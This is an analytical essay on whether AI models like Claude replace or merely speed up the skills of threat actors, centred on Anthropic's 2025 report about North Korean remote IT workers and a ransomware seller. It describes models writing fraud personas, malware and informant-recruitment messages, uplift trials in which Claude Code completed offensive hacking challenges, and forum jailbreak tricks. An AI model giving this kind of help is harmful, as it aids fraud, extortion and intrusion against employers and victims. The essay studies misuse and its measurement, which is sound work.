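# Anthropic's 2025 finding that some threat actors could not work without Claude

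## What Anthropic reported about North Korean IT workers

In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that North Koreans using false names held well-paid remote programming jobs but appeared unable to write code, or even a professional email, without Claude. The finding comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a collection of cases in which threat actors (people or groups carrying out cybercrime, fraud or espionage) misused the model. In the same report, Anthropic said that a person selling ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, appeared similarly dependent on Claude.

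Anthropic claimed that these workers were operationally dependent on AI, meaning they could not have carried out the operation at all without an AI assistant. This is a stronger claim than heavy use, which would have been unremarkable because many honest programmers use an AI assistant all day. But North Koreans had been running the operation for years before Claude existed, and any reading of the claim has to fit that history.

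### How the scheme runs

The North Korean IT worker scheme exists to earn foreign currency in breach of sanctions. North Koreans, most of them living in China or Russia, take remote technology jobs under false identities and pass the wages to the state. In May 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the U.S. Department of State, U.S. Department of the Treasury and FBI described the scheme at length in *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers*. They wrote of thousands of "highly skilled IT workers", who mainly built mobile and web applications. Some earned more than $300,000 a year.

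To get a job, the worker first steals or forges an identity, or rents one from a real person, and then creates a résumé, a simple portfolio website and a work history that uses the names of real Western companies. In 2022 the workers mostly bid for freelance contracts on online platforms, and they preferred text chat to video calls. They have to do more to get a salaried job, because the employer wants to see the applicant's face in an interview and send a laptop to a home address.

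*North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one such application, made in June 2025 to Nisos, a risk intelligence company. The applicant, a supposed AI architect from Florida, sent a résumé that copied the job posting almost word for word. In the interviews the candidate's eyes moved across the screen as if reading, and Nisos concluded that an AI tool was supplying the answers. The interviewers then asked how a hurricane they had made up had affected the candidate's home, and the candidate described some rain and wind. Nisos pretended to hire the candidate and shipped a rigged laptop to the address it had been given. The laptop's camera showed a closet stacked with other machines. About 40 devices were on the network there, some 20 of them in active use, and several invented people were holding jobs at different companies at once.

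That closet was a "laptop farm". Running one is the best-known job of a facilitator, a person outside North Korea who helps the workers get and keep their positions. The employer sends the company laptop to the facilitator, who keeps it switched on and connected so the worker can control it from abroad. The employer sees a connection from an American home. American facilitators also sell other services, such as appearing on camera for the workers, sitting interviews, lending out their professional networking accounts, and taking drug tests or giving fingerprints, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). The workers look for facilitators who are short of money. The wages pass through American bank accounts in stolen names on their way to North Korea, where the government takes an estimated 85 to 90 percent of the revenue.

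The FBI warned that some of the workers increasingly win jobs and then pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India or Nigeria, a fraction of the salary to do the work. In 2022, the three agencies had already described North Koreans passing contracts to outside programmers, so workers who could not do a job themselves had people to hand it to before chatbots were available to help.

### Its scale, and the charges of October 2026

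Nobody has a firm count of the workers. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a joint effort of eleven governments including the United States, Japan and South Korea, estimated in *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) that 1,000 to 1,500 of them were in China. It also found delegations of workers in at least seven other countries between January 2024 and September 2025. The U.S. Department of the Treasury put the workers' revenue at nearly $800 million for 2024 in a March 2026 press release, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*.

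American prosecutors can reach the facilitators more easily than the workers. On 13 October 2026 the Department of Justice announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices (*Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes*, 2026). Agents had gone to more than 40 homes in Texas that they knew or suspected to be laptop farms. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) dates these raids to 21–25 September. The department would not say whether the raids and the indictment were connected.

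The indictment covers a fairly small operation. According to *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026), prosecutors allege that two Americans and ten people in China held remote jobs at more than 70 companies from 2019 through 2025 and collected about $3 million in pay. One of the Americans allegedly supplied a name and a fraudulent driver's license so that a worker could get hired. The other allegedly hosted laptops at home and received about $190,000 from five employers. Prosecutors also named an Ohio resident as a co-conspirator but did not charge that person, who allegedly kept roughly two dozen company laptops online and moved more than $320,000 through accounts under false names. If the starting date is right, the group already held jobs about three years before ChatGPT came out.

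On 28 October, the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced sanctions on ten individuals and one entity over the schemes, in a release with the same title as the one from March. Later that month, a 62-year-old defense contractor pleaded guilty to letting co-conspirators use his identity and top secret security clearance in applications for almost 100 jobs during 2025. The applications had limited success, according to *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026).

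### The August 2025 case study

Anthropic described the workers' use of Claude in four phases, which follow the course of a job.

In the first phase, persona development, operators asked Claude for convincing professional backgrounds, technical portfolios and consistent career histories, and they looked up cultural references that a person with the claimed background would know. In the second phase, application and interview, they had Claude tailor résumés to job descriptions, write cover letters and prepare answers to technical questions. They also used it during coding tests.

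In the third phase, keeping the job, Claude helped with assigned programming, messages to the team and replies to code reviews, in which colleagues comment on a programmer's changes before accepting them. Anthropic judged about 80 percent of the usage to be consistent with active employment.

Anthropic described no specific use of Claude in the fourth phase, revenue. It cited FBI assessments that the scheme brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and added that each operator can "likely" now hold several jobs at once that would have been impossible without AI. The claim about multiple jobs is a guess, and Anthropic gave no figures for jobs per worker before or after AI. The American agencies had written in 2022 that a single worker often ran several identities and accounts.

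Anthropic also sorted the activity by type:

| Type of use | Share of activity | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend development | 61% | Building the parts of a website or app that users see, with common tools such as React, Vue and Angular |
| Programming and scripting | 26% | Python scripts, general coding, algorithms |
| Interview preparation | 10% | Mock interviews, coaching, practice answers |
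| Backend development | 3% | Server-side code and the interfaces between programs |

Nine tenths of the activity was therefore programming, and most of that was ordinary web development, the kind of work the agencies had described in 2022. Anthropic did not define "activity". It could mean conversations, messages or accounts, and the shares might differ considerably between these measures. The table's four rows add up to 100 percent, but none covers emails, chat messages or invented biographies, although help with communication is half of the argument that the workers depended on Claude. Perhaps Anthropic counted a request to polish a message under the programming task it belonged to, or perhaps the table covers only part of the usage.

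### The sample prompts and the signs of dependence

The case study includes several short prompts. In one, the user pastes in the emoticon ^_^ and asks what "the above thing" means. Another user asks for an explanation of a message, evidently from a colleague, about the first picnic of the season. A third, who is creating a false identity, asks which country the name Isabella Martinez comes from and what an Australian phone number looks like. Another request is for a summary of the user's experience in simple English words, without "AI terms", presumably to keep the employer from suspecting that a chatbot wrote it.

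The technical prompts are more mixed. One user asks how to check whether the programming language Go is installed, and another asks how to use Outlook, both beginner's questions. A third asks something a working engineer might well ask, which is how to set up Kafka (a system for moving streams of data) inside Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines).

Anthropic labels all of these examples "simulated", and its threat intelligence team created them, according to a caption in the web post that accompanied the report. They show what the team took to be typical. Readers cannot tell from them how often real users asked such things, or whether the same person was puzzled by the emoticon and setting up Kafka.

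Anthropic grouped the signs of dependence into technical work and communication. It wrote that the operators cannot build basic frontend components without step-by-step guidance, need AI for routine debugging, and use Claude to understand and answer technical requirements. In communication, they rely on AI for professional emails and messages, cannot explain technical matters unaided, use Claude to understand workplace norms, and generate replies that hide their weak English.

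Only some of the seven entries are claims of inability. Two begin with "Cannot", and the one about debugging comes close to such a claim. A competent programmer working in a second language might use Claude every day to interpret a requirement or smooth their English. The finding therefore depends mainly on the two "Cannot" entries, and Anthropic did not explain how it established either.

### How the wording hardened

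Anthropic became more certain over the course of the case study that the workers depended on AI. In the opening summary, it wrote that they had an "apparent dependency" on AI and "appear unable" to perform basic technical tasks. A page later, under the key findings, it described their "complete dependency on AI to function in technical roles", though in the next sentence it wrote that they "do not appear to be able" to write code. In the discussion of implications, it dropped the hedge and referred to operators who "cannot independently write basic code". It used "cannot" again in the list of signs on the following page. Anthropic presented no new evidence between the first version and the last that would account for the added confidence.

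Anthropic's web post, which many more people will have read than the full report, gives only the firm version of the claim, that the operators "cannot otherwise write basic code or communicate professionally in English". The post also says AI has "eliminated" the limit that years of training once placed on the number of workers, whereas the report said AI had "effectively removed" it.

The post also omits a qualification about the employers. In the report, Anthropic wrote that, "according to public reporting", the workers were keeping jobs at Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue. In the post, the company says it discovered North Korean operatives using Claude to get and keep jobs at such companies, and doesn't mention anyone else's reporting. Someone who read only the post would think Anthropic had seen the Fortune 500 jobs in its own data.

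### What Anthropic knew, and how it found the accounts

Anthropic's own evidence was the usage on its platform. Its information about the employers came from public reporting, and its information about the revenue came from the FBI. Anthropic also wrote that the workers' output satisfied their employers. Chat records alone could hardly show this, and Anthropic cited no employer.

Anthropic said the operation covered "a large number of accounts", but did not say how many, how many people were behind them, or over what period it had watched them. Several workers may have shared an account, or one worker may have kept several. Without a count of the people involved, nobody outside the company can tell whether the finding applies to a handful of weak programmers or to most of the North Koreans who were using Claude.

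Anthropic found the first accounts through recent public reporting on the scheme, and found more with the help of threat intelligence that other organizations shared privately. The search therefore started from workers someone had already noticed, who may not have been the most capable.

According to its post, Anthropic banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the activity and passed its findings to the authorities. It also improved its tools for collecting known indicators of the scheme (technical traces that tie an account to an operation) and matching them against activity on its platform. Anthropic did not report whether any of the workers lost their jobs after the bans.

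## The view that AI now replaces an attacker's skill

If the North Korean workers really could not write code, then Claude was doing the part of the job for which the regime used to need a trained programmer. The substitution view is that AI supplies skill the operator lacks, so unskilled people can do skilled work. Anthropic twice described the workers' technical competence as "simulated rather than possessed". On this view, someone who passed a coding test with Claude's help in March may be no better at programming in September, but can still do the job as long as Claude is available.

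### The bottleneck argument

Anthropic thought the finding mattered because of how the regime used to staff the scheme. North Korea, it wrote, recruited future workers young and trained them for years at places such as Kim Il Sung University and Kim Chaek University of Technology. Its argument, set out in steps, goes like this:

1. The regime could deploy only as many workers as it could train, and the training took years.
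2. With AI, a person can get and keep a programming job without that training.
3. So the supply of trained people no longer limits the number of workers.
4. Each worker can also hold more jobs at once, because AI does much of the work.
5. The scheme can therefore hold many more jobs, and earn much more, than before.

Most of the argument depends on step 2, the finding that the workers could not do the work without Claude. If they could already program and used Claude only to go faster, they would still have needed the long training, and the regime's supply of them would still be limited. Claude's only effect would be to let each worker take on more jobs.

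Step 1 is also open to doubt. Anthropic wrote only that training "likely" created a bottleneck. An unskilled worker could already hold a job by paying outside programmers part of the salary to do it. In The Verge's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat* (2025), Jacob Klein of Anthropic said that North Korea typically looks for people who have been to college, have IT experience or can communicate somewhat in English. A country has many more such people than graduates of two elite universities.

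Suppose, using invented numbers, that the regime trains 200 workers a year and each works for five years, so 1,000 are active at any time. If each holds two jobs, and each job brings in $50,000 a year, the regime has 2,000 jobs bringing in $100 million a year. If AI then cuts the training to a few weeks, and the regime sends out 3,000 people who hold three jobs each, it has 9,000 jobs bringing in $450 million a year.

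But each job also needs an identity that passes a background check, a facilitator with room for another laptop, and an employer willing to hire someone it has met only on a screen. The scarcest of these limits the number of jobs. If the facilitators in the example can host only 2,500 laptops, the scheme grows from 2,000 jobs to 2,500 and earns $125 million. Its earnings rise by a quarter, whereas in the first calculation they rose to four and a half times the original amount. About 830 workers with three jobs each could fill all 2,500 places, so when laptop space is the limit, AI gives the regime a reason to use fewer workers than it started with.

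Nobody outside the scheme knows which limit applies in practice. The American cases suggest that facilitators and willing employers are hard to find. The workers seek out Americans who are short of money, and even using the defense contractor's identity brought limited success with employers. Claude can invent a work history, but it can't keep a laptop at an American address or give fingerprints. The bottleneck argument is therefore a good reason to think one limit has loosened, but a much weaker reason to think the scheme has grown in proportion. A jump in the number of workers since 2022 would be better evidence, but there is no firm count to show whether one occurred.

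### The ransomware seller

Anthropic's second case of dependence involves a person in the United Kingdom, whom it tracks as GTG-5004, who had been selling ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. In this business model, called "ransomware-as-a-service", one party makes the ransomware and others use it to attack victims. The ransomware sold for $400, a full kit with a control panel for $800, and a tool for hiding other programs from antivirus software for $1,200. The seller advertised the products to criminals while claiming they were only for education and research.

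Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have built these products alone. The seller did not appear able to write or fix the encryption, the features that keep analysts from examining the program, or the parts that manipulate the inner workings of Windows. Anthropic also saw the product become more sophisticated in stages as the seller kept prompting Claude.

This is better evidence than Anthropic had on the IT workers in one respect. Anthropic attributed the operation to one person and banned one account, so it was less likely to be mixing up people of different ability. But the examples in the case study are the seller's advertisements, and it includes no real or simulated exchange between the seller and Claude. Anthropic wrote in its web post that the seller had sold the ransomware to other cybercriminals, but it identified no buyer and reported no victim. Readers have to take Anthropic's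 word that the malware was capable and that the seller lacked skill.

The two cases also involve different kinds of inability. Many working programmers couldn't do specialist tasks such as writing encryption code or manipulating Windows internals unaided. Anthropic's web post described the seller as having "only basic coding skills", which is more than it credited the IT workers with. The seller seems to have used Claude to do specialist work, while the workers, if Anthropic is right, had almost no skill and used it to do ordinary work.

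Anthropic drew the wider conclusion in the same report that investigators can no longer judge an attacker's skill by the complexity of the attack. Investigators have long taken an elaborate intrusion as a sign of a trained team, quite possibly working for a state, and a clumsy one as a sign of amateurs. This works only while few amateurs can mount elaborate attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that skilled teams mount 90 of every 100 complex attacks. An investigator who assumes a skilled team will usually be right. If AI lets amateurs mount 90 such attacks instead of 10, while skilled teams still mount 90, the same assumption is right only half the time.

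A third case prompted this conclusion. Someone used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. That person had given Claude a file of preferred methods, so they may not have been a beginner. The conclusion may well be right, but a case in which Anthropic knew the attacker had little skill would support it better.

### How the finding spread

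Much of the coverage dropped the word "appear". Klein told The Verge that Anthropic was seeing people "who don't know how to write code". The analyst firm Forrester told security managers in *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware* that the North Koreans "couldn't write code or communicate professionally without AI assistance". Anthropic had already dropped the hedge in its own web post, so writers who worked from the post would not have seen it there.

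Two other outlets left out the workers' dependence on Claude. Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) mentioned the fake profiles and the jobs. The BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers* described the workers as using AI to write applications, translate messages and write code, but did not repeat that they couldn't do these things themselves.

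Geoff White, who co-presents the BBC's podcast on North Korean hacking, *The Lazarus Heist*, told the BBC that the workers are often "sealed off from the outside world, culturally and technically", and that AI agents can help them overcome those barriers and get hired. This isolation is a reason to expect heavy use of Claude even if the workers are good programmers, since someone who grew up without the open internet might need help with an emoticon or a message about a picnic. White added that AI "isn't currently creating entirely new crimewaves", and that many ransomware intrusions still begin with phishing emails or known kinds of software flaw.

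### New cases in 2026

The judgement that some North Korean operators can't code has since also come from outside Anthropic. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) described a hacking group that the security company Expel attributes to the North Korean state with high confidence. Expel suspects that its members may have begun as fraudulent IT workers. The group targets software developers, mainly to steal cryptocurrency. According to WIRED's *AI Tools Are Helping Mediocre North Korean Hackers Steal Millions*, it took as much as $12 million in three months. It produced almost every part of the campaign by vibe coding, or describing the software to an AI in ordinary language and paying little attention to the code. Hutchins told the magazine that the operators "don't have the skills to write code" or to set up infrastructure.

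The group used tools from OpenAI and other American companies, so the pattern is not limited to Claude. It also took money from real victims, whereas Anthropic had reported no victims of the ransomware. Still, Hutchins, like Anthropic, judged the operators by what they produced with AI, and neither could watch them work without it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It contains no case on the North Korean IT workers. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without, and looks at speed, scale and depth. Its example of speed is break-ins completed in two to three hours, and its example of scale is individuals who handled dozens of victims at once. The report doesn't define depth, but it seems to mean how far an attacker gets into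 a victim's systems.

A skilled attacker can gain on all three, so uplift in this sense is compatible with either view of what AI does. It doesn't show whether an attacker could have managed without AI, and the striking claim of 2025 was that some could not. Anthropic nonetheless heads its main finding "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", though the text under that heading is mostly about labor and tools. Anthropic writes that AI has closed the gap in both between state-sponsored operations and individuals, who can now run campaigns that a year earlier would have required many skilled operators and specialist knowledge.

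One of its main examples is a lone French-speaking hacktivist, tracked as GTG-50029, who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist ran Claude for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use an AI model at the key owner's expense, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen data included about 140,000 records of people's political opinions. The hacktivist also built a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement. All this would once have taken a team. Anthropic introduces the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into serious threats, but it doesn't say what this one could do without AI.

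Another case in the same report is closer to substitution. An operator who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic spent several days using Claude to try to recruit people in Syria as informants on Uyghur armed units. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. There is little doubt that the operator lacked the skill Claude supplied, so the case gives some support to the part of the August 2025 finding about communication. It gives less support to the part about code, and some of the programmers in the report were clearly trained. Two members of one Chinese espionage group were studying at a university's school of computer and communication engineering, and one of them had interned at a security company.

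Anthropic also describes a fraud that had the same kind of limit as the laptop farms. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, but it still had to recruit real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media.

### Trials with and without AI

Measuring what AI adds requires comparing people who have it with similar people who don't. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, which the research organization RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with a technical background, attempted hacking challenges that included three complete attacks. Only half had AI models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

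AI helped much less than the substitution view would suggest. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without it. On the easiest one, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Larger gains for novices are what one would expect if AI makes up for missing skill, but the differences were generally not statistically significant and could be due to chance. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basics and perhaps the motivation to continue, but not enough help to finish.

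An earlier, smaller study, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025), gave 58 people help from a language model on defensive tasks. They raised fewer false alarms when looking for phishing emails and missed fewer attacks when looking for intrusions. However, spotting an attack with a model's advice is much easier than carrying one out.

The RAND trial is evidence against the idea that the chatbots of 2025 could make anyone a hacker. It is less relevant to the IT workers, whose daily work was ordinary web development. They had weeks or months to do that work, while the trial's participants had eight hours. The model also refused some requests from half of the participants who used AI, but there is no obvious reason for a model to refuse to help with a company's settings page. The trial casts more doubt on Anthropic's finding about the ransomware seller, whose work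 was closer to what the novices failed at, although the seller also had months.

The evidence changed within half a year. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used plain prompts that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. No novices took part this time, and nobody was defending the target systems, as someone might be in a real company. But if a person only has to install the program and restart it when it hangs, an expert has little advantage over a beginner. For break-ins of this kind, the view that AI replaces an attacker's skill fits the agents of 2026 far better than the chatbots of 2025.

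## The view that AI mainly speeds up people who already have skills

Claude Code could finish a break-in on a test system with almost no expert help, but that doesn't show how much such tools help beginners outside a laboratory. The amplification view is that AI mainly helps already capable people work faster and do more. This can be true even if Claude writes good code, because the user still has to know what to ask for, notice when the answer is wrong and work out which part to fix, which takes some knowledge of programming. In much of cybercrime, beginners could already buy or copy the code they needed. On this view, AI therefore adds little to what a beginner can already do but helps a trained programmer get through much more work.

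If this view is right about the North Korean workers, most of them were programmers who gave Claude routine tasks they could have done themselves, as legitimate employees do. Anthropic would then be wrong that they could not work without it.

### What forum users tell each other

The main evidence for the view comes from conversations among people involved in cybercrime. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums for words such as "Claude", "GPT" and "vibe coding". They kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Two researchers read 3,203 of these closely: 300 drawn at random, 300 drawn from across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model picked out as related to vibe coding. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

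The researchers found that low-skilled users got little from AI coding tools and found ready-made scripts more useful. Many had shown interest in "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safety restrictions, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had learned hacking or built working tools that way. People claiming to be the makers of one such product admitted it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT. From late 2024, tricks for bypassing ordinary chatbots' restrictions usually stopped working within a week.

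The users who reported success mostly had some skill already, and they used AI for ordinary programming, often in a day job or a hobby. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Another warned that without a basic grasp of the language, you can't tell which part of the code broke or how to ask ChatGPT to fix it. When one user posted a guide to getting malware past Windows Defender with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, another joked that if this was the next generation of malware, a threat analyst could work one hour a day.

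The finding is less exact than the size of the archive may suggest. The language model labeled 106 threads as cases where AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, which is the figure one would want for testing the substitution view, but the researchers found that these labels were almost always wrong and discarded them. Their conclusion therefore rests on their reading of the threads, and they give no success rate for beginners or anyone else.

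The evidence that skilled users gained from AI is also weak, since it consists of their own reports. Hughes and colleagues caution that people are bad at judging their own productivity. They cite an early-2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, in which software developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19 percent longer with it.

### Why code was not the main obstacle

Hughes and colleagues attribute the result to how cybercrime works as a business. In the 1980s, a few skilled people wrote their own tools and used them to break into networks. Toolmakers later started selling to people who could not write their own, but these customers needed so much help that selling attacks as a service became more profitable. A beginner today can pay someone to knock a website offline, or use an old script that its author gives away because it no longer works as well. The harder part of the business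 is dull work such as running servers, dealing with customers and cashing out.

A script from a chatbot therefore helps someone a lot if they would otherwise have nothing, but very little if they can download a working one.

The researchers also argue that newcomers learn through social ties. People join these forums for company and reputation as well as technical knowledge, and a chatbot can offer only the knowledge. Some users were annoyed when others filled the forums with AI-written posts. One wrote that there were plenty of websites for talking to a chatbot, and that people came to the forum for human interaction.

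### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues took a second sample, running to 10 July 2026, because better coding tools were spreading just as the original one ended. It held 175,290 threads, including those from the earlier period, and they read 575. From January onwards, many forum users took up Claude for vibe coding, as programmers in ordinary companies were doing. They used it mostly for the general software an illegal business needs, and much less for malware. Beginners often complained that they could get nothing useful from it. Complaints about "technical debt", meaning hastily written code that becomes hard to maintain, also became far more common.

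Hughes and colleagues conclude that vibe coding had spread widely by 2026 but worked well only for people who already had skills. This conclusion is less certain than their finding for the earlier years, because the language model chose 548 of the 575 threads, and they had warned that threads chosen this way are misleading when taken alone. Complaints are also a poor measure of how many beginners succeed, because people whose programs work have less reason to post about them.

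They answer that real success would show up anyway, because people would start selling guides and services based on it. They found no such market for AI-built hacking tools through 2025, but in 2026 they saw users requesting and advertising AI "skills", which may be the start of one.

Another pattern from 2026 fits both views. Users would announce that they had finished a piece of software with AI, then complain that they couldn't make any money from it. This supports the idea that code was not the main obstacle. But if some of these users were beginners, AI had enabled them to finish software and they lacked a buyer, whereas a North Korean worker with a salaried job already has one.

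### How far the forums resemble the scheme

Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out state actors and serious organized crime, which is the most important limit on using their work to judge Anthropic's claim. They also didn't study fraudulent employment. North Korean workers, whose task is to please an employer, have little reason to discuss their progress on a public hacking forum.

The explanation about ready-made tools also fits this case poorly, because an employer pays a programmer to change the company's own code, and nobody sells ready-made scripts for those changes. The nearest equivalent to such a tool is a freelancer who does the work for part of the salary. A worker who replaces the freelancer with Claude keeps more of the money but still cannot do the job without help.

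One forum thread comes close to the North Korean case. In late 2025, a freelance web developer complained that everyone now vibe codes several projects in React and then advertises as a professional with three to five years of experience. Anthropic had listed React among the North Korean workers' main uses of Claude. The complaint describes AI replacing skill in ordinary web development, but it comes from an annoyed competitor who did not say whether these people could keep a job once they had it. Another user replied that there was still room for developers who were better than the average vibe coder.

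### Microsoft on the same workers

Microsoft has studied the IT worker scheme directly and tracks the group behind it as Jasper Sleet. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025) reports that the workers had been using AI since 2024 to improve the "scale and sophistication" of their operations. In March 2026, Microsoft described AI as a "force multiplier" that speeds up attackers' work while people keep control of the goals, targets and decision to act.

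Members of Jasper Sleet used chatbots to list names that suited a false nationality and to extract the required skills from job postings. They used the app Faceswap to put their own faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to hide their accents in interviews. Once hired, they used AI to translate messages, answer technical questions and write code. Microsoft compared this to how many employees use AI in their daily work.

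But someone can control an operation without having the skills it needs. A worker who can't program may direct Claude, just as a manager who can't program may direct a team of programmers. Microsoft's account doesn't show whether the workers could code. It does rule out an operation that runs on its own, but Anthropic had never alleged one.

In places, Microsoft comes close to the substitution view. It wrote that AI "reduces the technical barrier for less sophisticated actors" setting up hidden infrastructure, and that malware developers can now update their tools without deep expertise at every stage. On how workers keep their jobs, it wrote that AI lets people meet expectations "even in unfamiliar domains". Depending on the worker, the unfamiliar domain might be a new programming language or programming itself.

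In October 2026, Microsoft returned to the subject in *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026). It ranked the country's most active groups on a four-stage scale: emerging, expanding, accelerating and operationalized. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Jasper Sleet and two other groups are at the top stage, meaning that AI is part of their whole workflow. Four other groups are at the accelerating stage and one is at expanding. Among other things, Jasper Sleet uses AI to keep the stories of several invented workers consistent.

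Microsoft still judged that people direct all these operations. But the technology is becoming more autonomous. In March, Microsoft had not seen attackers use AI agents on a large scale. Since late October, it has seen two North Korean groups, neither of them Jasper Sleet, using an open-source hacking agent called ARTEX.

The scale measures how much a group uses AI. Excellent programmers who used Claude in everything they did would rank at the top, and so would a team that could do nothing without it. Jasper Sleet's rank is therefore good evidence of heavy use, but it doesn't show whether AI amplified the group's existing skills or the group depended on AI to operate.

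### OpenAI's employment cases

OpenAI described what was probably the same scheme in February 2025, six months before Anthropic did. Its case study *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) reports that the company had banned dozens of accounts. The users had invented job applicants and people to give them references. After apparently getting hired, they used ChatGPT to write code, fix problems, message coworkers, and make up excuses for avoiding video calls and working odd hours.

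Anthropic later inferred from much the same uses that its users could not work without AI, but OpenAI did not draw that conclusion. In June 2025, OpenAI published another case study under the same title, about core operators who tried to automate résumé writing and contractors who helped fill in applications. The users got answers to coding assignments and to questions during live interviews. OpenAI wrote that they had probably built AI into every step "to increase their efficiency".

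OpenAI's wording fits the amplification view, but OpenAI didn't assess how well the users could program. It also could not establish their nationality or whether the June operations had succeeded. Since OpenAI wasn't asking whether the users could code, it was unlikely to report that they couldn't, so the lack of such a report counts only slightly against Anthropic's finding.

*OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, summarizes OpenAI's broader judgement that most bad actors use AI to speed up old methods and do not gain new offensive capabilities. But an old method can be new to the person using it, and a recruit who could never have held a programming job without AI would have gained a great deal.

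OpenAI has since reported similar help with language in other kinds of fraud. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that sounded less obviously non-native. This report, too, describes what the model was used for and does not claim that the scammers would have been helpless without it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) concerns Russian and Iranian influence campaigns.

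### What the companies stand to gain

Hughes and colleagues are wary of case studies from the security industry and press, because there are "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon". They add that AI companies and security vendors generally don't publish the data behind their reports. A security company sells protection against the threats it describes, and Microsoft's March post includes a long list of its own products for readers to use. For an AI company, a warning about misuse can also advertise how powerful its model is.

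Anthropic disclosed serious misuse of its own product, which it might have kept quiet about if it had cared only about sales. That is a good reason to believe the misuse happened, but a much weaker reason to believe the workers were helpless without Claude. The second claim makes Claude look very capable, since it implies that the model can get someone who can't write basic code through a job at a Fortune 500 company.

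OpenAI has something to gain from the milder account, because a company has less to answer for if its chatbot makes criminals faster but gives them no new abilities. In the same update, OpenAI said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. Hughes and colleagues declare no competing interests, but they openly criticize AI hype and may be slower than others to notice when alarm is justified.

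## Whether the operators lacked skill, and whether bans would stop them

Anthropic and OpenAI could each see only what the workers typed into their own products, so both had to judge the workers' abilities from their requests for help.

### What a chat record can show

Two hypothetical workers each have 100 programming tasks in a month. The first does 70 alone and asks Claude about the 30 that are tedious or unfamiliar. The second can't do any of them, so he asks Claude about 30 and passes the other 70 to a teammate, a freelancer or another company's chatbot. Anthropic receives 30 requests from each. If the requests read alike, Anthropic can't tell from its logs which worker would still have a job without Claude.

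A larger number of requests wouldn't settle it either, because a competent worker with three jobs has more to ask about than an incompetent one with a single job. Anthropic also found that about 80 percent of usage was consistent with active employment. That figure is the share of the workers' Claude use that went on their jobs, so it doesn't show how much of their work they did with Claude. A worker who asked Claude only ten questions a month, all about work, would score 100 percent even if they did the rest of the job alone.

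The content of the questions is more useful. In one of the simulated prompts, the user asks what a line beginning "postgres://" means. It is the address of a database on the user's own machine, with a default name and password, and people who build the server side of websites see such lines constantly. Such a basic question from someone with an engineering job is real evidence of missing skill, because competent engineers rarely need to ask it.

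The strength of the evidence depends on how the analyst found the question. Suppose that in a given month half of unskilled workers ask something this basic, and only one skilled worker in 50 does. If the analyst picks a worker at random and assumes the two kinds are equally common, a single such question raises the chance that the worker is unskilled from 50 percent to about 96 percent. But an analyst who reads that month's logs from 1,000 skilled workers will find about 20 who asked one, enough to fill a page with examples. Anthropic did not report how many workers' logs it read or how many of those workers asked such questions.

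Skilled programmers also ask basic questions. Someone good at JavaScript who has never used Go might well ask how to check whether it is installed. A pattern over several weeks would be stronger evidence that a user lacked skill, for example if they kept asking the same question or pasted in one error message after another without ever trying a fix. Anthropic may have seen such a pattern, as its phrase "step-by-step AI guidance" suggests, but it published no exchange long enough to show it.

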